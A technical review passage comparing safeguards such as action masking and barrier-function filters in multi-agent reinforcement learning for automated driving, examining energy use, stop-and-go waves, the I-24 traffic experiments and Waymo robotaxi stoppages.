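Some studies of simulated traffic report the energy that learning cars use, but they compare complete driving systems. The system with a safeguard also differs from the others in policy, reward and training method. Such a comparison can show that the safeguarded system has fewer crashes and that strict safety need not make trips longer, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the safeguard. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the safeguard, but they did not measure energy.

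### Early safeguards for connected cars

Han and Miao (2020), in *Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Feedback Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a planner for motorway cars that share their speeds and lanes. Each car's policy chooses twice a second whether to keep its lane or move left or right. A barrier-function filter, running 100 times a second, then looks for the safe steering and acceleration closest to what that choice requires. If none exist, it tries the policy's next-best choice. The car makes an emergency stop only if all three choices fail.

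This safeguard combines projection, replacement and a full stop, in that order. Each car learned by itself and treated the others as part of its surroundings. A later version of the work extended the method to multi-agent learning.

Han and Miao compared their planner with a standard car-following model, to which they added lane-changing rules. The planner achieved higher traffic flow and a better comfort score in light traffic, but the two were about equal in heavy traffic. Since the car-following model has neither a learned policy nor this filter, the comparison can't separate the effect of the policy from that of the filter.

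In the study, interventions increased quickly with traffic. The filter changed 4,416 actions per episode with 100 cars and 242,976 with 900. If every car made one decision in each of the episode's 2,000 steps, the intervention rate rose from about 2 to 13 percent. Han and Miao count each change as an avoided collision, which probably overstates the number avoided, because a cautious check also rejects some harmless actions. Without the filter, however, a crash usually ended the episode within the first few steps.

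The comfort score gives a car zero points during an emergency stop, one point for a lane change, and two or three points for staying in its lane, depending on its acceleration. Han and Miao report only the average score, so readers cannot tell how many cars stopped.

In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, a supervisor replaces dangerous actions, while a mask removes only actions that make no sense, such as moving into a lane that does not exist or accelerating at top speed. The supervisor's gains in speed and safety therefore provide little evidence about how well masking works as a safeguard.

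Chen and colleagues also varied the penalty for collisions in the reward. With a weight of 10, the cars averaged 24.77 m/s and had a collision rate of 0.1. With a weight of 100 or more, there were no collisions, but the speed kept falling, from 24.09 m/s at 100 to 23.62 m/s at 10,000. The supervisor was probably on in these runs, because the speed at the standard weight of 200 matches the supervisor's result in medium traffic. The choice of reward can therefore change the average speed by more than 1 m/s even when the safeguard stays the same.

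*Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning...* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses masking to prevent collisions. Each car chooses among seven actions: keeping speed, changing lanes to the left or right, braking, and three levels of throttle. A barrier-function check removes each action for which it finds no safe control. If it removes all seven, the car makes an emergency stop. The braking action uses at most half of the available brake force, so the mask can often leave a milder option than a stop.

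The tests put the cars in the CARLA simulator with one dangerous vehicle that either ran a red light or braked suddenly on a motorway. The table shows the share of runs without a collision. The version without a shield used the same neural network as the full system.

| Scenario | No shield | Shield with a simpler network | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 20% | 86% | 94% |
| Motorway | 2% | 90% | 90% |
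| Crowded motorway | 0% | 70% | 78% |

The shield accounts for most of the improvement in safety, but it did not prevent every crash. Without communication between the cars, the full system's collision-free rate fell from 94 to 44 percent at the intersection and from 78 to 48 percent on the crowded motorway.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shield also makes traffic more efficient. Their evidence is the total reward, which adds up the cars' speeds over time. On the crowded motorway, it was 724 with the full system and 109 without the shield. But a car that crashes early adds little to this total, so much of the gap may reflect the collisions. The paper does not report average speeds or the number of emergency stops, so the mask could have caused many needless stops without this showing in the results.

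### Small speed corrections on a motorway ramp

Hegde and Bouroche built their 2025 safeguard, MARL-HSS, on the learning method of Chen and colleagues. The earlier supervisor relies on a central computer near the ramp, whereas MARL-HSS gives each car its own projection filter. The newer test is less realistic in one respect, because all its cars are automated and connected, while the earlier test included human drivers.

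In 100 test runs at each traffic level, the unshielded cars averaged 6.3 crashes in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic, while the shielded ones had none.

| Traffic | Average speed with shield | Average speed without shield | Effect of shield on time per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 2–6 cars | 28.36 m/s | 27.70 m/s | 0.8 s shorter |
| Moderate, 4–8 cars | 26.54 m/s | 27.32 m/s | 1.1 s longer |

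Both differences are smaller than the one Chen and colleagues produced by changing the collision penalty. The policies also had different amounts of training, because Hegde and Bouroche tested the best one from each training process. In light traffic, the best policy with the shield had trained for 13,200 episodes, and the best without it for 19,800. They trained with three random seeds and give no margin of error for the speeds, so the results are consistent with the shield having little effect on speed.

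If the slowdown in moderate traffic is real, the filter's strict limits could explain it. The filter requires a half-second gap, about 13 metres at these speeds, plus a small buffer. It runs 15 times a second, and in each step a car can use up at most 3.25 percent of its spare distance beyond that requirement. A car with 10 metres to spare can therefore close the gap at no more than 4.9 m/s, and a car with 2 metres to spare at no more than 1 m/s. The filter also allows for the worst acceleration the car ahead could choose. These limits would rarely matter with two cars on the road but would matter more often with eight.

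Hegde and Bouroche chose the 3.25 percent setting to keep the cars safe and the corrections smooth. They did not measure stops or energy, or report how other settings would have affected speed.

More recently, Xu and Alrifaee found that performance at their intersection depended less on the exact reward settings with a barrier-function reward than with two hand-designed rewards. Using a barrier-function reward could therefore make future comparisons of safeguards less sensitive to tuning.

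### A hierarchical system with energy scores

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) reports both travel time and energy for a complete multi-agent system. The system divides driving into two levels. At the upper level, a policy in each car picks one of five manoeuvres: cruising, speeding up, yielding, or changing lanes to the left or right. At the lower level, a controller carries out the manoeuvre by solving an optimisation problem at every step, with barrier conditions that keep the car away from other cars and the edge of the road.

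This resembles a projection filter, but it has no separate nominal action to correct. The controller chooses the acceleration and steering that best serve the manoeuvre among those that satisfy the conditions. It also learns some of its safety settings, including how quickly the margin may shrink. Yielding reduces the car's speed by a set amount, so the policy can plan to slow down early without stopping.

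The researchers tested the system in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 15 cars in a merging scene, 30 at an intersection, 30 on a roundabout, 25 at a bottleneck and 40 at a tollgate. A car succeeds if it reaches its destination and fails if it crashes or leaves the road. A failed car remains as an obstacle for two seconds, and a new car enters immediately.

HMARL-CBF was compared with six other learning methods. One, CoPo, trains cars to coordinate, and two others try to keep the average number of safety violations low. None of the six checks actions while the car is driving. The table compares CoPo with the basic version of HMARL-CBF. Time and energy are per-car averages divided by the success rate, and lower is better.

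| Scene | Success, CoPo | Success, HMARL-CBF | Time, CoPo | Time, HMARL-CBF | Energy, CoPo | Energy, HMARL-CBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 48% | 99% | 669 | 165 | 13.81 | 14.10 |
| Intersection | 73% | 97% | 688 | 317 | 5.68 | 5.56 |
| Roundabout | 80% | 99% | 515 | 403 | 12.31 | 9.89 |
| Bottleneck | 75% | 99% | 652 | 241 | 6.93 | 7.37 |
| Tollgate | 0% | 99% | – | 369 | – | 8.40 |

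The gain in safety is large. The highest success rate that any comparison method reached in any scene was 85 percent, on the roundabout. Increasing the collision penalty did not close the gap. At the bottleneck, CoPo's success rate fell from 75 to 66 percent when Ahmad and colleagues multiplied its safety penalties by ten.

HMARL-CBF still has a few failures even though the paper proves that its barrier conditions keep the cars safe. The proof applies to the controller's simplified model of a car, while MetaDrive simulates the physics in more detail. Some cars also got stuck, so small corrections did not rule out standstills here either. When the researchers narrowed the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, success at the intersection dropped from 97 to 90 percent, partly because cars could not finish changing lanes and ran out of time.

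The systems differ in too many ways to credit the safeguard with the results. HMARL-CBF has ready-made manoeuvres and a built-in vehicle model, which the others lack. Its lower-level reward discourages strong acceleration and steering, which could save energy without any safeguard. HMARL-CBF trained for 300,000 iterations, while the main comparison methods trained for a million and used more than 2,000 hours of individual driving experience.

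### Undoing the division by success

Ahmad and colleagues divide time and energy by the success rate because a system whose cars crash early would otherwise appear efficient. A crashed car leaves the simulation and uses no more energy, which lowers the average.

However, dividing average energy use by the success rate overcorrects for unfinished trips. Suppose a complete trip uses 10 units of energy and half of 100 cars crash halfway. The 50 cars that arrive use 500 units and the 50 that crash use 250, so the average is 7.5 units per car. That is below the 10 units a complete trip uses, but dividing it by the 50 percent success rate gives 15, which is too high.

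The divided score is the total energy used by all cars for each car that arrives, which a transport planner might well want to know. But it mixes the energy used in driving with the energy wasted by crashes, and only the first could show whether a safeguard makes cars drive more efficiently.

Multiplying each score by its success rate undoes the division. For merging, CoPo's score of 13.81 becomes 6.6 and HMARL-CBF's becomes 14.0. On the roundabout, 12.31 and 9.89 both become 9.8, so HMARL-CBF's apparent advantage there comes almost entirely from the division.

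The energy used on a complete trip should lie between the two figures. It equals the divided score if crashed cars used no energy, and the undivided score if they used as much as cars that arrived. The table shows this range for CoPo and for two versions of HMARL-CBF. The grouped version uses the same safeguard but trains the upper policy on the combined rewards of groups of cars.

| Scene | CoPo | HMARL-CBF, basic | HMARL-CBF, grouped |
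|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 6.6–13.8 | 14.0–14.1 | 12.0–12.1 |
| Intersection | 4.1–5.7 | 5.4–5.6 | 3.4–3.6 |
| Roundabout | 9.8–12.3 | 9.8–9.9 | 7.7–7.8 |
| Bottleneck | 5.2–6.9 | 7.3–7.4 | 4.8–4.9 |

In the merging and bottleneck scenes, the basic version apparently used more energy per complete trip than CoPo, regardless of where the crashes happened. At the intersection, it also used more if CoPo's crashed cars had used more than about 7 percent of a full trip's energy. On the roundabout, the basic version used about the same or less.

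The grouped version used less energy than CoPo at the intersection, roundabout and bottleneck. The merging result depends on how far the crashed cars drove.

These ranges are approximate. They assume that the cars that crashed and those that arrived had routes of the same average length, but a car with a short route has less time to crash. CoPo's completed trips may therefore have been shorter, which would make its driving appear more energy-efficient than it was. Crashed cars also block the road for two seconds, so some of the others have to brake. The scores also vary between runs, and the standard deviation of CoPo's merging score is 1.25, much larger than the difference between its score and the basic version's.

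Dividing energy by success rate distorts the score most when nearly every car fails. On the roundabout, the MAPPO-Lagrangian method had a success rate of 2 percent and an energy score of 104. Undoing the division reduces the score to about 2, which would make the method appear to use by far the least energy in the scene. Neither number usefully measures how efficiently its cars drove.

HMARL-CBF's advantage in travel time is more certain. Even without the division, CoPo's cars spent an average of 321 steps in the merging scene, compared with 163 for the basic version of HMARL-CBF, and they also spent longer in the other three scenes. CoPo's completed trips must have taken even longer than its average, because crashes remove cars early and lower that figure. On the roundabout, however, the basic version was slower than a method that gradually increased the number of cars in training, with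 a time score of 403 compared with 333.

### What the energy scores leave open

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the others on both time and energy in all five scenes. This holds for the divided scores if one takes the best of their four versions for each comparison. No single version had both the shortest time and the lowest energy score in any scene.

The grouped version had the lowest energy score in every scene. Compared with the basic version, it reduced the score by 14 percent in the merging scene and by 22 to 38 percent in the others. Its trips took 9 to 22 percent longer, except in the roundabout, where they took 7 percent less time. Both versions have the same safeguard, so a change in how the policy learns can alter energy use by more than a third. A similar difference between two complete systems is therefore weak evidence about their safeguards.

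The paper attributes some of the saving to early yielding. The researchers drew each car's ten most recent positions and looked for manoeuvres in the pictures. They saw cars slowing down to keep their distance, and they write that this avoids abrupt braking and so reduces energy use.

The explanation is plausible but untested. The paper includes no run without the yielding manoeuvre and no count of hard braking or full stops. It also gives neither a formula nor a unit for energy, so it is unclear whether the score would differ between gentle and hard braking. In a petrol car, slowing down early saves energy mainly if it lets the car keep more of its speed.

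Some of their other tests changed one part of HMARL-CBF at a time. When they replaced the lower-level controller with one that had no barrier conditions, every car failed in four of the five scenes, and only 14 percent succeeded at the intersection. Too few cars completed their trips to measure how much the barrier conditions raise or lower energy use.

In another test, the cars kept the barrier conditions but picked their manoeuvres at random. In the merging, intersection and tollgate scenes, this raised the energy score by less than 4 percent but the time score by 29, 81 and 93 percent. Choosing good manoeuvres evidently saved a lot of time in these scenes but little energy. On the roundabout and at the bottleneck, random choices also raised the energy score by more than a third.

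The results for different numbers of cars raise doubts about how well the energy score reflects stopping. Ahmad and colleagues write that energy tends to fall as traffic gets denser, because it is negatively correlated with time. But the score fell clearly only on the roundabout, from 10.48 with 20 cars to 9.95 with 40. In the merging scene it rose from 14.03 with 10 cars to 14.47 with 20, and elsewhere it hardly changed. If denser traffic had caused many more full stops, the energy needed to regain speed should have raised the scores noticeably. Either the cars rarely had to stop, lower cruising speeds offset the extra energy, or the score does not measure it well.

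### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares masking with correction while also measuring energy, full stops or re-acceleration. No published study of multi-agent driving is known to do so, although one may exist, since researchers use many names for the same safeguards. Song's intersection simulation included both a masked and a corrected system, but it did not isolate the effect of the safeguard or measure stops or energy.

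The simulation by Xu and colleagues could supply the missing figures with fairly small changes. It already calculates every car's speed ten times a second, which is enough to count full stops and add up the kinetic energy each car regains afterwards. The researchers would have to add a mask using the same braking-path check, preferably in two versions, one with only a few possible accelerations and one with many. Replacement and projection both prevented all collisions under that check. If the masks did too, crashed cars would not distort the energy figures.

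## Stop-and-go waves and stopped robotaxis on real roads

When a car brakes in dense traffic, the drivers behind it have to brake too, often harder. This can create a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow or stationary cars that moves backwards along the road as each driver slows down and speeds up again. Experiments with real cars show that these waves raise fuel use considerably and that one smoothly driven car can damp them. None of the cars used action masks, so the experiments show how abrupt braking could affect other drivers but not how often a mask would cause it.

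### How one driver's braking grows

A line of cars is string stable if a dip in speed shrinks as it passes from each car to the next, and string unstable if the dip grows. Suppose a safeguard brakes one car as hard as possible for a single 0.1-second step, slowing it from 50 to 48 km/h. If each following driver then slows by 10 percent more than the one ahead, the 34th follower stops completely. If each car has a mass of 1,500 kg, the line up to that follower loses about 2.3 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly 200 times as much as the first car loses. If each driver instead slowed by 10 percent less than the one ahead, the 34th follower would slow by less than 0.1 km/h.

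Drivers amplify a dip partly because they react late. The gap ahead shrinks during the delay, so they have to brake harder than the car in front did. In a simple model, each driver responds in proportion to the difference in speed, after a delay of T seconds:

acceleration = k × (speed of the car ahead − own speed), with both speeds taken T seconds earlier.

This line is string stable only if k·T is at most ½. With a delay of one second, drivers must therefore brake at no more than 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed difference. Drivers who react this gently need long gaps, because when the car ahead slows by 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 10/k metres, which is 20 metres at k = 0.5. Drivers who keep shorter gaps must react more strongly, which can make the line unstable.

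Automating speed control does not necessarily solve the problem of stop-and-go waves. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that adaptive cruise control can also make the waves grow.

### Twenty-one cars on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, studied these waves by placing 21 or 22 cars, minivans and pickups on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around, with gaps of about 7 metres between them. University employees drove all but one of the vehicles and were told to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened. A trained driver steered the remaining car, and a computer could take over its speed. A camera at the centre tracked every vehicle, and a device in each one recorded its fuel consumption.

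With 7-metre gaps, drivers in the simple model need a k of at least 1 to stop from 7 m/s without a collision. Any delay longer than half a second then makes the line of cars unstable. On the track, a wave appeared in all three experiments within 55 to 161 seconds, although there were no junctions, lane changes or obstacles to trigger it.

The researchers let each wave continue for at least 45 seconds and then changed how the one special car drove:

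- In experiment A, its computer held a steady speed that an observer had chosen, and slowed down only when safety required it.
- In experiment B, the trained driver did the same without the computer.
- In experiment C, the computer chose the speed itself, based on the car's average over the previous 38 seconds.

The controller in experiment A works much like blending. Suppose it is travelling at its target speed of 7.5 m/s, 10 metres behind a car doing 5 m/s. It requests about 6 m/s, a weighted average of the two speeds. As the gap shrinks, it gives the target less weight, and at 6.6 metres it would request a full stop. If both cars were travelling at the same speed, it would do so only at 4.5 metres.

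The table compares traffic during the wave with the best period under control. Throughput here is the number of vehicles passing a point per hour.

| Measure, for all vehicles | Experiment A | Experiment B | Experiment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel, litres per 100 km | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard-braking events per vehicle per km | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Throughput, vehicles per hour | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

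Fuel consumption fell by 43, 22 and 28 percent. The human driver in experiment B also achieved a large saving, so the benefit came from steady driving and did not depend on automation. In experiment A, the saving works out at about 12 millilitres of petrol per hard-braking event avoided, similar to the calculated fuel for one stop from moderate speed.

The results of experiment A depended heavily on the controlled car's target speed. At 6.5 m/s, throughput was slightly lower than during the wave. At 7.5 m/s, the car matched the average speed of the traffic and hardly needed to slow down. When the researchers raised the target to 8 m/s, the car kept catching up with the one ahead, and a wave formed again. The controller could command a full stop throughout, so a strict last-resort stop is compatible with smooth traffic if the car rarely gets close enough to the one ahead to need it.

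The percentages probably overstate what such a car would save in ordinary traffic. They compare the wave with the best controlled period, and each experiment was a single run of less than ten minutes. The instruction to close gaps also encouraged waves. The throughput figures are particularly uncertain, because the highest value in experiment A, 2,133 vehicles per hour, came after the researchers switched off the controller. In experiment C, traffic used less fuel and flowed faster before the wave than under control.

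The waves arose from ordinary human driving, so replacing masks with smaller corrections would not eliminate them. A safeguard that brakes abruptly could start more waves, but Stern and colleagues did not test this.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

A motorway also has lane changes, ramps and trucks. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities and carmakers tested the idea with 100 cars in live traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. According to *CIRCLES*, the consortium's report to the US Department of Energy, the cars made up roughly 2 percent or more of the traffic around them.

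*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-level system. A central computer suggested target speeds for different parts of the road, using every-second reports from the test cars and commercial traffic data that were typically about three minutes old. A controller in each car then adjusted the car's speed based on the target and the vehicle ahead. Some of these controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, while others used hand-designed rules.

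Jang and colleagues trained the learned controllers in simulation, with a reward that encouraged low fuel use by both the automated car and the human-driven cars behind it. Each car learned as a single agent and did not communicate directly with the others, so the study did not test multi-agent learning.

An earlier version of the learned controller had a safeguard that estimated the time to a collision, using a deliberately exaggerated speed for the car. If the estimate fell below six seconds, the safeguard replaced the policy's action with braking at 3 m/s². For two cars travelling at 30 m/s, this happened at a gap of 30 metres. The reward penalised these overrides. It also penalised large gaps, because otherwise the policy could save the most fuel by standing still.

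In one simulation with this version, the first car replayed a recorded drive that included a brief stop. Of the 200 cars behind it, one in twenty was automated. The automated cars slowed early enough to avoid stopping, and the fuel efficiency of the whole line improved by about 13 percent. The policy learned to smooth traffic even with hard braking as a last resort.

The learned version used on the road adjusted only the speed and gap settings of the car's own cruise control. Before the test, Jang and colleagues simulated this version with 4 percent automated cars and two designs for the central speed planner. The table shows how the results differed from traffic without automated cars.

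| Simulated traffic | Fuel used per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go wave | 17–23% lower | 2–3% higher | 2% lower |
| Bottleneck | 3% lower | 15% higher | 9% higher |
| Free flow | Almost unchanged | 2% higher | Almost unchanged |

The controller saved a lot of fuel only when there was a stop-and-go wave to smooth. A version designed for low speeds also cut fuel use by 25 percent or more in free-flowing traffic, but mainly by driving at least 28 percent slower. A fuel saving is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the change in speed.

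Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, found that a single car with a hand-designed controller in one of the four lanes reduced the oscillations in speed and the speed differences between vehicles. Roadside cameras tracked all the vehicles on a four-mile stretch of road, so the researchers could measure the effect on other drivers.

The project aimed for an energy saving of at least 10 percent, but the actual saving in the road test is harder to establish. Most vehicles on the road belonged to other people, so the researchers had to calculate their fuel use from their movements. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) acknowledges that the project's energy results depend heavily on the accuracy of these calculations. To check them, the researchers ran a Toyota RAV4 on rollers in a laboratory. Traffic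 also varies from day to day, so any difference from mornings without the test cars could be due to changes in demand or weather.

*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) compares more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories that the cameras recorded over 40 days with smoother trajectories that keep the gap to the car ahead below 0.1 miles (160 metres). It estimates that smoothing would cut average carbon dioxide emissions by 9.8 to 14.1 percent, depending on the lane, and nitrogen oxides by 29 to 36 percent. Fuel savings should be similar to the carbon dioxide reduction, since carbon dioxide emissions closely follow fuel use in petrol and diesel vehicles. A small number of automated cars might achieve only part of these potential savings.

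### Masked speed limits on the same motorway

Interstate 24 also has a system that uses multi-agent reinforcement learning and action masking to control electronic speed-limit signs instead of cars. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues installed it on 67 sign controllers along 17 miles of the road in March 2024 and described it in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* (2025). Every 30 seconds, each controller chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

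The mask makes drivers slow down in stages. A sign may show at most 10 mph more than the next sign down the road. If traffic has slowed and one sign shows 30 mph, approaching drivers might see 70, 60, 50, 40 and then 30, but never a drop straight from 70 to 30.

The controllers set the speed limits in order, starting with the sign furthest down the road. Each mask uses the limit already set for the next sign ahead, which avoids the worst-case problem of the merge point.

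In its first six months, the system made about 35 million decisions. Additional safety rules overrode the learned policy as little as 2 percent of the time. The system warned drivers about slow traffic 14 percent more accurately than an earlier rule-based algorithm and responded to unexpected congestion with 75 percent less delay. In preliminary data, the crash rate was 26 percent lower than a year earlier, though other changes may explain part of that difference.

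These results suggest that masking can support gradual slowing when the designer builds that into the rule. They do not show how a mask over a car's accelerations would affect traffic, because drivers can ignore a sign and they still choose how hard to brake. Zhang and colleagues expected many drivers to ignore the signs, and assumed in training that only 5 percent would deliberately follow the limits.

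### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

Robotaxis provide real examples of many automated vehicles stopping in traffic. Waymo, the largest operator in San Francisco, is not known to train its cars with multi-agent learning and action masks, so its incidents are evidence of how much such stops disrupt traffic, not of which type of safeguard causes them.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco and switched off traffic lights at major intersections. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped during rides across the city, and that videos showed several in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped and blocked traffic, and the company suspended service that evening.

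Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. During a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. They made so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo did not say how many cars stopped or for how long.

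Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the fleet normally sends 10. If an outage raises that to 25, a backlog builds by five requests a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes for an answer. A precaution that rarely delays any one car can therefore block many streets when the whole fleet needs it at once.

Waymo has an interest in how the public understands the incident, and its explanation leaves some questions open. Axios reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, which could have prevented some cars from contacting staff. It also warned that hundreds of immobile robotaxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake, flood or fire. The main harm would then be the delay to emergency services, which measures of energy and average travel time don't include.

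Three days after the power cut, Waymo announced a software update that gives its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The update affects when a car waits, not how hard it brakes. This is consistent with the roundabout simulations, where an overly cautious safety condition reduced throughput more than abrupt braking did.

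During the outage, Waymo also told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in groups. A parked car has lost as much kinetic energy as one that stops in a traffic lane, but it delays far fewer people. Where a car stops can therefore affect traffic more than how it stops.

Robotaxis blocked streets again in 2026, for different reasons. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio park, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. The congestion may have trapped them, so this is weak evidence about safety stops, but it does show that a long wait can drain an electric car's battery. At the 700 watts that Ahn and colleagues assumed for auxiliary systems, a car standing still for an hour uses as much energy as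 a 1,500 kg car loses in 17 stops from 50 km/h. A robotaxi's computers and sensors probably use more.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams in November when they could not get through flooded streets during a storm. Stopping may well have been safer than driving into deep water, and a small correction to speed or steering would not have made a flooded street passable. Waymo temporarily paused its service. When more storms approached the following week, it stopped all service in the city indefinitely at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the cars could get stuck (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). This kept the cars from blocking flooded streets but left passengers without the service.
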